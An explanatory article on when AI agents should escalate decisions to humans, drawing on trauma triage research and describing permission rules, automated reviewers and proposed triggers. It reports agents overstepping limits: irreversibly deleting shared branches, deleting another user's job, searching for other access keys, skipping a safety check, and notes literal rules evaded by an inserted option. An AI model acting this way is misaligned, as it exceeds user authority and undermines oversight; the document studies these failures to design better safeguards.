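# When AI agents should hand decisions to humans: setting, measuring and governing the threshold

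## The decision to escalate and its two errors

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code, calling other software or sending messages. This definition comes from Anthropic's study of how people use its models, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). The field has no agreed definition, but this one fits most current products. People give agents tasks with many steps, and at each step the agent either goes ahead or escalates, which means passing the decision to a person. The agent makes this choice even when nobody notices it. As DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) point out in *Act or Escalate?*, an agent that makes a tool call or commits a change has already chosen not to ask.

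The agent can get this choice wrong in two ways. One is under-escalation, in which it acts alone on a case that a human should have decided. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example adapted from the company's incident log. A user asked a coding agent to clean up old branches, which are parallel versions of a program's code. The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine, and the deletion was irreversible.

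Over-escalation is the opposite error, in which the agent, or a check placed on it, asks a human about a case the agent could safely have handled. A typical example is a coding agent that halts until its user authorises a visit to google.com. Answering one such question takes a few seconds, but answering hundreds uses up the attention the user will need for a dangerous case.

### Three ways a decision reaches a human

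**The agent asks.** The model judges that it should stop and asks its user a question. Anthropic had a model sort 500,000 completed turns in Claude Code, its coding agent, by the reason for stopping. The most common reason was to offer a choice between approaches (35%), and only 11% were requests for approval before an action. Most of these questions are requests for information or a preference, so the person answering usually isn't checking whether an action is dangerous. Claude Code asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, which suggests that it responds to difficulty to some degree, though Anthropic warns that it may still stop at the wrong moments. An agent can also keep working after it asks. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models an agent that continues to search for the answer and withdraws its question if it finds the answer before the human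 gets to it.

**A fixed permission rule stops the agent.** Users of Claude Code can write rules that allow a tool, deny it, or ask for the user's approval each time. The software checks the deny rules, then the ask rules, then the allow rules, and applies the first one that matches, so a narrow allow rule cannot make an exception to a broad deny rule. Anthropic stresses that the software enforces these rules, not the model. Instructions in a prompt influence what the model tries to do but don't change its permissions. An ask rule is therefore a mandatory trigger, a condition that forces escalation however confident the agent is. A deny rule blocks the action without consulting anyone. The weakness of these rules is that they match commands literally. A rule against commands that begin with "git push", which publishes code to a server, misses the same command with an option inserted between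 the two words.

**An automated reviewer stops the agent.** The reviewer is a second model that checks a proposed action before it runs. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the one in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex works inside a sandbox, a restricted area where it can read files, edit some of them and run local commands. Anything beyond that needs approval. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions within OpenAI, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 needed approval. Manual approval would have interrupted a user for all 720. The reviewer approved 713 and denied 7. After four of the denials Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked.

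Seven denials thus produced three escalations. The two are worth counting separately because a reviewer can block an action without a human learning of it. The reviewer in Claude Code works similarly. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the agent responds to a block by looking for a safer path or asking the user directly, and three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, return the user to manual approval.

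Current products combine these mechanisms, and they affect one another. According to Anthropic's guide to permission modes, when the automated reviewer is on in Claude Code, ask rules still force a prompt, but the software also nudges the model to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions. An operator who counts only permission prompts will therefore miss the change in how often the agent asks clarifying questions.

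### Why triage is a fair comparison

Emergency medicine has dealt with a similar choice, triage, for much longer. In *Triage in Medicine, Part I*, Iserson and Moskop (2007) use the term only when health care resources are at least modestly scarce, a health worker briefly assesses each patient, and the worker follows an established system or plan. The last condition excludes ad hoc decisions, as well as many current deployments of agents, where nobody has written down which cases should go to a person.

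The clearest similarity is that human time is limited in both cases. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* treats it as a resource for which questions from several tasks compete, much as patients compete for a surgeon's time.

Ambulance crews and AI agents also both have to decide before the facts are known. *Calculating trauma triage precision* (Lossius, Rehn and colleagues, 2012) describes some mistriage as unavoidable, because crews decide soon after the injury and with limited diagnostic equipment. An agent has to decide before anyone knows whether the user would have objected.

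The two errors do unequal harm. Under-triage, sending a patient to a lower level of care than the condition needs, can deny someone the resuscitation that would have saved them. Over-triage, sending a patient to a higher level than necessary, harms other patients by taking staff and money away from those with greater needs. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju build the same asymmetry into their model of agents, where a wrong action is worse than using human labour to answer a question, but that labour always counts as a loss.

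The closest medical parallel is the decision to call a trauma team. Many hospitals have two levels of alert. A full alert brings specialists from several departments to meet the ambulance, while a limited alert brings fewer people. Someone has to choose between them based on a report from the ambulance.

The comparison is still imperfect. A patient who gets only a limited alert in a Swedish hospital still sees the surgeon on call, and a senior trauma consultant stands by in case the alert is upgraded. When an agent does not escalate, its action may run with nobody watching. Unlike a triage nurse, who assesses other people, an agent deciding whether to ask is assessing itself. Permission rules and automated reviewers are closer to the nurse's position because they stand outside the agent.

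### The two-by-two table

To count both types of error, an operator needs to know whether each case went to a human and whether it needed to.

| | Needed a human | Did not need a human |
|---|---|---|
| **Escalated** | a: correct escalation | b: over-escalation |
| **Not escalated** | c: under-escalation | d: correct autonomous action |

The base rate is the share of all cases that need a human, (a + c) divided by the total. It depends on the incoming cases, and changing the threshold does not affect it.

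*A prospective stepped wedge cohort evaluation of the new national trauma team* (Linder, Holmberg and colleagues, 2019) provides real numbers for the table. The study, known as TRAUMALERT, followed five Swedish hospitals serving 1.2 million people before and after a change in the criteria for calling a trauma team. Under the former criteria, the hospitals treated 1,187 patients. Here, "escalated" means that the hospital called the full team, and "needed a human" means that the patient was severely injured, which the study defines as an Injury Severity Score (ISS) above 15. Trained coders calculate this score after the event by grading each injury, squaring the highest grade in each of the three worst-injured body regions, and adding the squares.

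| | Severely injured | Not severely injured | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Full trauma team** | 43 | 107 | 150 |
| **Limited team or none** | 50 | 987 | 1,037 |
| **Total** | 93 | 1,094 | 1,187 |

The base rate is 93 out of 1,187, or 7.8%. Four error rates follow from the same counts.

| Rate | Formula | TRAUMALERT, former criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate: share of cases needing a human that did not reach one | c / (a + c) | 50 / 93 = 53.8% |
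| False-alarm rate: share of cases not needing a human that reached one anyway | b / (b + d) | 107 / 1,094 = 9.8% |
| Share of escalations that were needless | b / (a + b) | 107 / 150 = 71.3% |
| Share of unescalated cases that were misses | c / (c + d) | 50 / 1,037 = 4.8% |

### One group of patients, two under-triage rates

Trauma researchers use the word "undertriage" for two different rates. The same 50 patients, who were severely injured but did not get the full team, were 53.8% of all severely injured patients and 4.8% of all patients who did not get the full team.

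The low base rate accounts for most of the gap. The share of unescalated cases that were misses equals the miss rate times the base rate, divided by the proportion of cases not escalated. Here that is 0.538 × 0.078 ÷ 0.874, or about 0.048. If the hospitals had never called the full team, they would have missed all 93 severely injured patients, but this share would have risen only to 7.8%. An agent that never asks a human can look good for the same reason. If one action in a thousand needs a human, 99.9% of the actions the agent takes alone will be fine.

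The two measures can move in opposite directions. The new Swedish criteria cut limited alerts from 988 to 531, and nearly all of the reduction was among patients without severe injuries. With fewer of these patients in the denominator, the lower measure rose from 4.8% to 7.1%, while the miss rate fell from 53.8% to 49.4%. Neither change was statistically significant, but a hospital that tracked only one measure could have misjudged whether its triage was getting better or worse. Linder and colleagues consider the miss rate more robust for comparisons over time. They see its main drawback as the lack of a defined acceptable level, whereas the other measure has an official tolerance of 5%.

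The discrepancy also appears outside Sweden. *Injury Severity Score Precision for Determining Undertriage in Trauma Consultation Patients* (Dunham, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports that 363 severely injured patients at a trauma centre in Ohio did not get a full team. The under-triage rate was 64.2% as a share of the 565 severely injured patients, but 21.7% as a share of the 1,671 patients who did not get a full team.

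"Overtriage" has a similar problem. Linder and colleagues use it for the share of full alerts that were needless (71.3%). *The advanced machine learner XGBoost did not reduce prehospital trauma mistriage* (2021), a simulation study that draws partly on the same Swedish registry, uses it for the false-alarm rate. Calculating that rate requires a good count of patients with minor injuries who triggered no full alert, which hospitals rarely have. Rehn, Eken and colleagues (2009), in *Precision of field triage in patients brought to a trauma centre*, avoided the measure because this group is large, hard to define and seldom considered for a trauma team. The Swedish registry includes patients without an alert only if their injuries are serious, so cell d depends heavily on how many limited alerts the hospitals raise. The false-alarm rate works out at 9.8% under the old criteria and 16.9% under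 the new ones, although needless full alerts barely changed (107 before, 104 after).

Operators of agents have an advantage here because software can log every action, including those nobody reviewed. They also use different terms for the same table. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), a test of whether agents know when to ask for help, scores precision, the share of an agent's questions that were relevant, and recall, the share of obstacles needing an answer that its questions addressed. Low precision corresponds to over-escalation and low recall to under-escalation.

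### What counts as needing a human

Logs show which cases the agent escalated, but determining which cases needed escalation requires a reference standard, a test applied later to decide whether a case needed a human. The choice of standard changes the measured error rates. Lossius and colleagues applied eight definitions of major trauma to the same 1,384 patients at a Norwegian hospital. With only the definition changing, the miss rate ranged from 12.9% to 28.4%, and the share of trauma team calls that were unnecessary ranged from 57.5% to 89.4%.

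A user's approval of an agent's action doesn't show whether the agent needed to ask. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, but it suspects that many do so by reflex, so the figure doesn't establish that 97% of the prompts were needless. Judging whether a prompt was needed requires something else, such as a careful second look at the action or evidence of its effects.

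The table also leaves out the agent's confidence, which matters once an operator sets an escalation threshold. This is the level of estimated risk or confidence at which a case goes to a human, and it works only as well as the estimates behind it. An agent is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that 90% of the decisions it makes with 90% confidence are right. Suppose only 70% of those decisions are right, and the operator has told the agent to escalate anything below 80% confidence. The agent will act alone on all of them, although the operator wanted a human to see decisions this unreliable. An underconfident agent makes the opposite mistake and escalates decisions it could have made itself.

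### The questions to settle

Anyone who sets an escalation threshold has to answer the following questions:

1. How many errors of each type are tolerable?
2. Which cases must go to a human whatever the agent's confidence?
3. For the remaining cases, at what level of risk does asking cost less than acting?
4. Can the agent judge its own chance of error well enough to apply that level?
5. Should a second model check the action before anyone interrupts a person?
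6. When a case does reach a person, how often does that person stop a bad action?
7. How many cases can the available reviewers judge properly in a day?
8. How can the operator count misses among cases that no human saw?
9. Who may change the threshold, and on what evidence?

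## How emergency medicine sets limits on triage errors

Trauma researchers usually judge triage against limits from the American College of Surgeons. The College inspects hospitals that want recognition as trauma centres, and since 1987 it has verified those that meet its standards. Level I centres can treat any injury, and Level II centres can treat a wide range. Level III centres treat mild to moderate injuries and transfer patients who need more care.

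Under-triage can happen at two points in a trauma system. An ambulance crew may take a severely injured patient to a hospital without the necessary specialists, or the right hospital may not call its trauma team when the patient arrives. Researchers apply the same limits to both errors, although the consequences for the patient can be very different.

### The limits since 2006

Since 1986, the College has published guidance on where ambulances should take injured patients, according to the CDC, the US public health agency. *Simple modification of trauma mechanism alarm criteria published for the TraumaNetwork DGU* (Braken, Amsler and Gross, 2018) describes how the College's numerical limits changed between two editions of its standards manual.

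| Edition | Under-triage | Over-triage |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | below 5–10% | 30–50% |
| 2014 | below 5% | below 25–35% |

Over-triage here usually means the share of trauma team alerts that turned out to be unnecessary. A rate of 50% means one unnecessary alert for every necessary one, and a rate of 35% means about one for every two.

Not everyone adopted the lower over-triage limit. *A regional trauma system to optimize the pre-hospital triage of trauma patients* (Bouzat, Ageron and colleagues, 2015) still gives it as 30–50%. *Evaluation of Prehospital Undertriage in Relation to Trauma Team Activation* (Düsing, Hagebusch and colleagues, 2024) puts the maximum at 50%, a decade after the College tightened it. A hospital with 45% over-triage would therefore pass or fail depending on which limit was applied. Both papers give the under-triage limit as 5%.

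By contrast, the current edition of the American College of Surgeons' *Resources for Optimal Care of the Injured Patient* (2022) requires every trauma centre to review its over- and under-triage rates (Standard 7.2) but sets no percentage for either. It does set numerical targets for other things. In a Level I or II centre, for example, a trauma surgeon must reach the bedside within 15 minutes of the patient's arrival in at least 80% of the most serious alerts.

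The 2014 limits may no longer bind hospitals. The American College of Surgeons' *VRC 2022 Standards Q&As* tell hospitals to use only the 2022 edition, though they add that some old criteria moved into broader standards. The College also wanted a shorter manual and reduced the number of standards from 387 to 110, according to *ACS Committee on Trauma Releases New Standards* (2022). A newer edition of the manual, *Resources for Optimal Care of the Injured Patient*, came out in October 2026 and takes effect in October 2027.

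The percentages seem to rest more on expert judgement than on outcome data. The College revises its manual through groups of specialists, and for the 2022 edition it also drew on more than 2,000 comments from hospital leaders, medical associations and others. Bouzat and colleagues introduce the limits with the word "theoretically". Researchers who compare triage results against the limits cite them as recommendations and don't offer evidence that, for example, more patients die at 8% under-triage than at 4%. Such evidence would be hard to collect, because hospitals differ in their patients and in how they count errors.

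### Why the College tolerates needless alerts

The limits allow far more over-triage than under-triage because a miss does more harm than a needless alert. Crews decide with little information, so catching nearly every severe injury means calling the trauma team for many patients who turn out not to need it. Braken and colleagues studied the criteria of a German trauma network, which were deliberately less strict than the German Trauma Society's evidence-based recommendations in order to miss fewer severe cases.

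A network of 13 hospitals in the French Alps asked emergency physicians to grade each patient A, B or C at the scene and to choose the hospital by grade. Bouzat and colleagues compared 2,572 graded patients with 856 ungraded patients. Under-triage, which here meant taking a severely injured patient to a Level III centre, was lower with grading (17.6% versus 37.2%), but over-triage was higher (76.6% versus 57.3%).

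The physician's assessment may have contributed as much as the grading scale to the lower miss rate. More than half of the ungraded patients had no physician at the scene. Under-triage among ungraded patients was 42% without a physician and 13% with one.

Even when the priority is avoiding under-triage, a health system can't keep increasing over-triage, because trauma centres have limited capacity. *Undertriage of major trauma patients in the US emergency departments* (2014) estimates that more than a third of major trauma patients in American emergency departments were under-triaged. Level I and II centres would have needed 51.5% more capacity to accommodate them all, an increase the study describes as infeasible. The actual requirement would be higher, because nobody can identify exactly the missed patients in advance.

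### How hospitals perform

Few hospitals come close to both limits. *Accuracy and influencing factors of the Field Triage Decision Scheme* (Kang, Jung and colleagues, 2022) cites a systematic review of 21 studies in which under-triage ranged from 1% to 71.9% and over-triage from 19% to 79%. This spread comes partly from real differences between trauma systems and partly from the competing definitions of both rates.

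Four studies of trauma triage all defined a severe injury as an Injury Severity Score above 15. Braken and colleagues studied a Swiss hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital called its trauma team for 1,378 adults, of whom 326 were severely injured, and did not call it for another 80 severely injured patients. Düsing and colleagues studied 3,754 patients whom ambulances brought to 12 top-level trauma centres in Germany and Switzerland. Bouzat and colleagues studied the French Alps network. Kang and colleagues checked whether 2,438 patients at a Korean Level I centre had met the official criteria for transport to such a centre.

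The table puts their results on common measures. Some of the figures appear in the papers, and the others follow from the published counts.

| Study | What counts as escalation | Base rate | Miss rate | Share of unescalated cases that were misses | Share of escalations that were needless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braken and colleagues | Trauma team called | unknown | 19.7% | unknown | 76.3% |
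| Düsing and colleagues | Trauma team called | 7.0% | 15.3% | 1.4% | 77.3% |
| Bouzat and colleagues, graded patients | Taken to a Level I or II centre | 46% | 17.6% | 39% | 52% |
| Kang and colleagues | Met the transport criteria | 35.0% | 30.0% | 20.0% | 48.6% |

The Swiss and Korean papers both report under-triage of about 20%, but they measure it differently. The Swiss figure is a miss rate, while the Korean figure is the share of severely injured patients among those who did not meet the criteria. The Korean miss rate was 30%. The over-triage rates of 76.3% in Switzerland and 76.6% in France also measure different things. The French figure is a false-alarm rate, and only about 52% of the patients taken to Level I or II centres in France lacked severe injuries.

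The base rate of severe injury has an even larger effect. The German-led study and the French network had similar miss rates, 15.3% and 17.6%. But among patients who were not escalated, 1.4% were severely injured in the German-led study and 39% in the French network, because severe injuries were much more common among the French patients. The 12 centres in the German-led study are therefore well within a 5% limit on severe injuries among non-escalated patients, but their miss rate is about three times that limit. Braken and colleagues compare the limit with the miss rate, while the Swedish TRAUMALERT team does not. A 5% limit has little meaning unless its denominator is stated.

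Over-triage is easier to judge. In all four studies, the share of needless escalations exceeded the 2014 limit, and the Swiss hospital had more than three needless alerts for each necessary one.

Much of the Swiss under-triage came from staff not applying the criteria. Of the 80 severely injured patients who got no trauma team, 72 met at least one criterion for calling it. Braken and colleagues calculate that calling the team for those 72 would have cut the miss rate to 2.0%. This assumes that staff would still have used their own judgement to call the team for 15 other severely injured patients who met no criterion. If the hospital had used only the criteria, it would have missed 23 of the 406 severely injured patients, or 5.7%.

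Judgement also helped in the German-led study, where strict use of the national guideline would have raised the miss rate from 15.3% to 23%. Ambulance crews were apparently noticing things the guideline left out. A second check can also help staff apply the criteria they already have. Braken and colleagues describe a programme for injured children that cut under-triage from 15% to 5% by checking the criteria at registration and letting nurses call the trauma team themselves.

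Many US emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index to sort all arriving patients, not only trauma patients. A nurse assigns each patient a level from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (least urgent), and can make the same two errors.

*Overtriage and undertriage in a prehospital system over 7 years* (Carenzo, Barra and colleagues, 2013) gives error rates for a system that, like the Index, covers all kinds of complaint. It analysed 122,384 ambulance responses that a dispatch centre in Novara, Italy, managed between 2005 and 2011. Median over-triage was 10.0% and median under-triage was 1.5%. The abstract gives no denominators, so these rates can't be compared with the College's limits. In 2011 over-triage was 20% for cardiac calls and 2% for mental health calls. An overall average would hide this difference, just as it would hide differences between tasks for an agent that both edits files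 and sends payments.

### Who gets missed

Triage disproportionately misses old patients, and many of those it misses have head injuries. In the German-led study, severely injured patients who got no trauma team had a median age of 80, compared with 55 for those who did. Of the missed patients, 42.5% had a brain injury and no other serious injury. None had a systolic blood pressure below 90, one of the standard warning signs. The missed patients in the Swiss hospital were also older on average (69 versus 57) and had worse head injuries, yet they were more alert when first examined.

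This last point helps explain the misses. Crews assess consciousness with the Glasgow Coma Scale, which runs from 3 to 15 (fully alert). Hasler, Rauer and colleagues (2021), in *Inter-hospital transfer of polytrauma and severe traumatic brain injury patients*, studied 9,595 patients in a Swiss register of serious injuries. Among those over 65 who scored 13 to 15 on arrival at a major trauma centre, between 60% and 75% had a severe brain injury. The register admits only patients with serious injuries, so these percentages don't apply to everyone with a head injury, but they do show that a high score is weak evidence against a severe brain injury in an older patient.

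Patients with an isolated severe brain injury were also more likely to go to the wrong hospital first. Of these patients, 34% reached the major trauma centre by transfer from a regional hospital, compared with 26% of all patients in the register.

Criteria based on the type of accident are of limited help with older patients. The Swiss hospital's list included falls from three metres or more, so an older person who falls over at home does not qualify on that ground. Staff may also apply the criteria less carefully to older patients. Braken and colleagues cite an Australian study of about 58,000 patients in which crews followed the triage protocol 74% of the time, and less often for women and older patients.

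A hospital could meet a limit on its overall miss rate and still miss a large share of its older patients. Agents may have a similar weakness, since the dangerous actions they fail to hand to a human are likely to look routine, just as the deletion of the shared branches looked like ordinary tidying.

### What a miss costs

A strict limit on under-triage makes sense if under-triage leads to deaths, and there is some evidence that it does. Kang and colleagues report that severely injured patients did better in some of Korea's regional trauma centres than in other hospitals, and that patients taken directly to those centres did better than those transferred there. Düsing and colleagues also accept that earlier research links under-triage to higher mortality. In the French network, about two more patients per hundred survived than a standard model predicted, but that comparison can't separate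 the effect of triage from the effect of good treatment.

Other results point the opposite way. In the German-led study, 5% of the missed patients died within 48 hours, compared with 10% of the severely injured patients who got the trauma team. In the Swiss hospital, 7 of the 80 missed patients died (8.8%), compared with 79 of the 326 who got the team (24.2%). A standard score had predicted nearly the same mortality for both groups, 22.8% and 22.4%. Hasler and colleagues found that 8% of transferred patients died, compared with 14% of those admitted directly. After they adjusted for age, injury severity, consciousness and other factors, patients admitted directly still had 1.66 times the risk of death.

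These results don't show that under-triage is harmless or even good for patients. Crews are more likely to recognise patients who are visibly close to death, and adjustment can remove only part of the resulting difference between recognised and missed patients. In the German-led study, the missed patients had a median injury score of 17, against 22 for the others, and needed intensive care half as often. The Swiss register also leaves out anyone who stayed in a regional hospital, including those who died there before a transfer.

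The German-led result also rests on only 40 patients. Two of them died, which gives the 5% death rate, but the data are compatible with a true rate from under 1% to about 17%. Both patients who died were in their nineties and had severe brain injuries. Düsing and colleagues say they don't know whether the missed patients would have done even better with the team.

All 12 hospitals in the study were top-level centres, and the same medical team treated patients with or without an alert. A hospital like that can notice and correct its mistake within minutes. The study therefore provides some evidence about the consequences of a missed alert in a well-equipped hospital, but very little about the consequences of taking a patient to a hospital with no neurosurgeon.

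### What carries over to agents

An operator can copy emergency medicine's practice of limiting under-triage and over-triage together, because an agent could meet the first limit alone by always escalating, or the second by never escalating. The under-triage limit should apply to the miss rate, the share of decisions needing a human that the agent fails to escalate. That rate doesn't fall just because few decisions need a human.

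The asymmetry between the errors also applies to agents, but its size should depend on the action. Deleting branches from a shared server with no backup is like taking a patient who needs surgery to a hospital that can't perform it. A bad edit inside a sandbox is closer to a missed alert in one of the German centres, because someone can still correct it. An operator who tolerated the same number of needless questions for both actions would waste attention on the edits or take too much risk with the deletions.

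Publishing limits and error rates is useful even when nobody meets the limits. Because the College stated its limits and researchers reported the rates, outsiders can see how far trauma centres fall short. The Swiss hospital learned that most of its misses came from staff overlooking the criteria. It could discover this only by counting the severely injured patients for whom nobody had called the team. The College's current rule requires hospitals to review both rates but doesn't fix a percentage in the same standard. This is also a sensible starting point for an operator who doesn't yet know its agent's error rates.

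The College's percentages should not be applied to AI agents. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 10 need a human, and it escalates all 10. An over-triage limit of 35% would allow it only about 5 needless escalations. A team that could comfortably handle 50 would have no reason to be so strict, especially if the extra escalations helped catch one more dangerous action.

The 5% limit on under-triage would fail for a different reason. It would forbid even one miss in this batch, because one miss out of 10 is a 10% miss rate. That might be right for payments or irreversible deletions but too strict for most other work.

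## Writing rules that always trigger escalation

When even one missed case is unacceptable, an operator may want a mandatory trigger, rather than the agent's own estimate of risk, to decide whether a person sees the case. Doctors have written and tested similar triggers, called clinical decision rules, for decades. These rules combine findings, usually three or more, from a patient's history, examination or simple tests. Some only give a probability, but those that prescribe an action, such as taking an X-ray, are the closest medical counterpart to a mandatory trigger.

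### How doctors made the Ottawa ankle rules

Ankle injuries are common in emergency departments, but few of them are fractures. Canadian doctors used to X-ray most of these injuries, though they usually thought a fracture was very unlikely. *Methodological standards for the development and evaluation of clinical prediction rules* (Cowley, Farewell and colleagues, 2019) describes three main stages in making a rule for a problem like this: derivation, validation on new patients, and a study of the rule's effect on practice.

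In the derivation stage, researchers record many candidate signs for each patient, find out who had the condition, and look for a small set of signs that separates the two groups. The Ottawa team used recursive partitioning, which splits the patients by one sign after another until each subgroup contains mostly patients with the same outcome. *Decision rules for the use of radiography in acute ankle injuries*, published in 1993, reports how the method reduced 20 candidate signs to a refined rule. A doctor should X-ray the ankle if the patient has any of the following:

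- pain or tenderness at the back edge or tip of the bony bump on the inner side of the ankle
- the same on the outer side
- inability to put weight on the foot, both right after the injury and for four steps in the emergency department

The researchers then validated the refined rule on new patients. It caught all 50 ankle fractures, so its sensitivity (the share of true cases a rule catches) was 100%. With only 50 fractures, the true sensitivity could still have been as low as 93%. The researchers estimated that the rule would reduce ankle X-rays by 34%.

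The third stage matters because an accurate rule changes nothing if doctors ignore it. In *Implementation of the Ottawa ankle rules* (1994), ankle X-rays fell by 28% at a hospital that introduced the rule and rose by 2% at one that did not. *Multicentre trial to introduce the Ottawa ankle rules* (Stiell, Wells and colleagues, 1995) then followed 12,777 patients at eight hospitals. Doctors were trained with a one-hour lecture, handouts, pocket cards and posters, and could still order any X-ray they wanted. The share of patients who had an ankle X-ray fell from 82.8% to 60.9%, or about 1,400 fewer X-rays in a year than at the old rate. Patients without a fracture spent 54 minutes in the department if they had no X-ray and 87 minutes if they had one.

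Stiell and colleagues also telephoned patients to look for missed fractures. Ten of the 2,033 patients they followed up had a fracture that was found only after they went home. Seven of the ten had not been X-rayed, but the doctor had applied the rule correctly to only one of those seven. All ten healed normally. The researchers had no such data for the year before the rule, so we can't tell from the trial whether misses became more or less common.

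*Diagnostic accuracy of the Ottawa ankle rule to exclude fractures* (Gomes, Chau and colleagues, 2022) pooled 15 studies of adults and found a sensitivity of 91%, below the 97% to 99% reported in earlier reviews. Individual results ranged from 59% to 100%. Two sets of results account for 113 of the 130 missed fractures, so the average may describe few hospitals well. The rule also flagged three quarters of the patients who had no fracture, but it still saves X-rays because doctors without it order even more.

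Getting doctors to use a rule is a separate problem. According to *Awareness and use of five imaging decision rules for musculoskeletal injuries*, between 53% and 59% of clinicians use the ankle rules. *Effectiveness of implementation strategies* describes a trial in which pop-up reminders in the record system raised use from 62% to 93%. *Are Electronic Notifications in Imaging Order Communication Systems an Effective Means* reports that an electronic notification made no difference at another hospital, where 45.1% of X-ray requests met the rules before it and 45.7% after. Permission software avoids this problem because nobody has to remember to apply a trigger.

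### High-risk and moderate-risk criteria

The ankle rule covers one decision about one joint. Ambulance crews in the United States choose a hospital for any injured patient using a longer list, the American College of Surgeons' *National Guideline for the Field Triage of Injured Patients*. The guideline, which an expert panel revised in 2021, fits on one page and has two tiers.

The red tier lists signs of high risk, such as a suspected skull fracture, an inability to follow commands, or a heart rate higher than the systolic blood pressure. A patient with any one of them goes to the highest-level trauma centre within reach. The yellow tier lists signs of moderate risk, such as a fall from more than ten feet or the death of another passenger in the same car. A patient with any one of these also goes to a trauma centre, but not necessarily the highest-level one. This tier also has a section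 for the crew's own judgement, which ends with the instruction "If concerned, take to a trauma center".

Each red criterion catches few patients on its own. *National guideline for the field triage of injured patients* (Newgard, Fischer and colleagues, 2022) reports that systolic blood pressure below 90 has a sensitivity of 19% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. Because any one criterion is enough to trigger escalation, the whole list catches many more patients than any single criterion, but it also produces more false alarms.

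To decide whether a sign belonged on the list, the panel used the positive likelihood ratio, which is the sensitivity divided by the false-alarm rate. For low blood pressure it is 19 ÷ 5, or 3.8, so the sign is 3.8 times as common in seriously injured patients as in others. A new criterion needed a ratio of at least 2, or a comparable result on a second statistical measure. The panel could remove a criterion if several studies put its ratio between 1.0 and 1.5, or if no evidence supported it.

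The previous edition used a different test: at least 20% of patients with a sign had to be seriously injured. That share depends on the base rate. If 10% of patients are seriously injured, about 30% of those with low blood pressure will be, so the sign passes. If only 1% are, the share is under 4% and the sign fails. An operator who compares triggers across teams has the same problem, because a trigger can look useless in a team whose agents rarely do anything dangerous. The likelihood ratio avoids this problem, but it doesn't measure workload. At a base rate of 1%, about 26 of every 27 alerts for low blood pressure would be needless.

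The panel used judgment alongside its tests. It kept the criterion for motorcycle crashes despite a ratio of only 1.0 to 1.2 in a single study, and widened it to other vehicles and horses. It kept pregnancy beyond 20 weeks because these patients may need a hospital with obstetric care, although pregnancy doesn't necessarily make serious injury more likely. It also raised the blood pressure limit from 90 to 110 for patients aged 65 and over. A limit of 90 catches only 4% to 5% of seriously injured older patients, while 110 catches 13% to 29%.

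### The price of one criterion

A criterion that looks weak on its own may still catch patients whom the rest of the list would miss. Removing it and counting what changes is a useful way to check. Braken and colleagues did this for the Swiss hospital's criterion for occupants of cars and trucks, which triggered a call to the trauma team after a crash at 50 km/h or more, or one that deformed the car body by at least 50 cm. They simulated the list with and without this criterion on the 1,378 patients for whom the hospital had called the team.

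| | All criteria | Without the car and truck criterion | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients without severe injuries who meet a criterion | 913 of 1,052 (86.8%) | 656 of 1,052 (62.4%) | 257 fewer (24.4 points) |
| Severely injured patients who meet none | 15 of 326 (4.6%) | 23 of 326 (7.1%) | 8 more (2.5 points) |
| Share of alerts that are needless | 913 of 1,224 (74.6%) | 656 of 959 (68.4%) | 6.2 points lower |

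Braken and colleagues report a 24% fall in over-triage, measured here as the false-alarm rate, and a 2.5% rise in under-triage. Both figures are percentage points. In relative terms, needless alerts fell by 28% and misses rose by about half, from 15 to 23. The share of alerts that were needless fell by only about 6 points.

In the simulation, dropping the car criterion prevented 257 needless alerts and added 8 misses, or about 32 fewer alerts per extra miss. Calling the team for a Glasgow Coma Scale score below 9, instead of below 14, prevented only 28 needless alerts and added 9 misses, or about 3 per miss. A hospital that needed to reduce its alerts would do far better to drop the car criterion than to tighten the coma score limit. Whether avoiding 32 needless alerts justifies one more miss depends on the consequences of each.

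Of the 38 severely injured car occupants who met the criterion, 30 also had another warning sign on the list. However, the simulation covers a single hospital and leaves out the 80 severely injured patients for whom staff had not called the team.

### Five triggers for agents

Under the ankle rule, doctors decide whether to X-ray by looking for signs they can check before they know whether the ankle is broken. A trigger for an agent also needs to rely on something the agent can check beforehand. "Escalate if the action would cause serious harm" is useless as a trigger because the agent would first have to make the judgement that the trigger should replace. "Escalate before deleting a branch on a shared server" is usable because the agent can see from the command whether it applies.

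A first list could contain five triggers.

| Trigger | What the agent or its software can observe before acting | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| The action is irreversible | The type of command (delete, overwrite, send, publish); whether a backup exists | Whether anyone still needs what the action would destroy |
| It affects other people or shared systems | Whether the target is on the user's machine or a server; its recorded owner; labels such as "production" | Who relies on the target without owning it |
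| Data leaves the trust boundary, the set of systems the operator trusts | The destination, compared with an approved list; text that looks like a password or key | Whether ordinary text is confidential |
| It spends money | The amount, the payee, whether the payment repeats, the total so far | Later charges that depend on usage |
| The user never gave the authority | The user's own messages; where a password or key came from; whether a safety check has just refused the action | What the user meant by a vague request |

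Four of these overlap with Anthropic's default block rules for Claude Code, a list of more than twenty that a second model applies. Those rules also cover actions that weaken security, such as switching off logs or editing the agent's own permissions. They have no separate group for spending, but an agent that buys things needs a limit on the running total as well as on each payment. Without a limit on the total, ten small purchases will pass where one large one would not.

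Two cases in Anthropic's incident log show what simple checks could catch. In one, a user asked an agent to "cancel my job" on a shared group of computers, and the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Checking the recorded owner would reveal whether the job belonged to someone else, though not whether the user had meant a different job of their own. In the other, an agent wanted to share a script for debugging and prepared to upload it to GitHub Gist. Because Gist is an outside service, the destination alone was enough reason to ask a human first.

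Exceeding the user's authorisation is the hardest trigger to write as a fixed condition. One agent met a login error and began searching through files for other access keys. Another retried a failed release with an option that skipped the safety check. Software can recognise both patterns, but deciding what a user has authorised often means interpreting language. Under Anthropic's rule, whatever the agent chooses on its own is unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and asking "can we fix this?" does not give permission.

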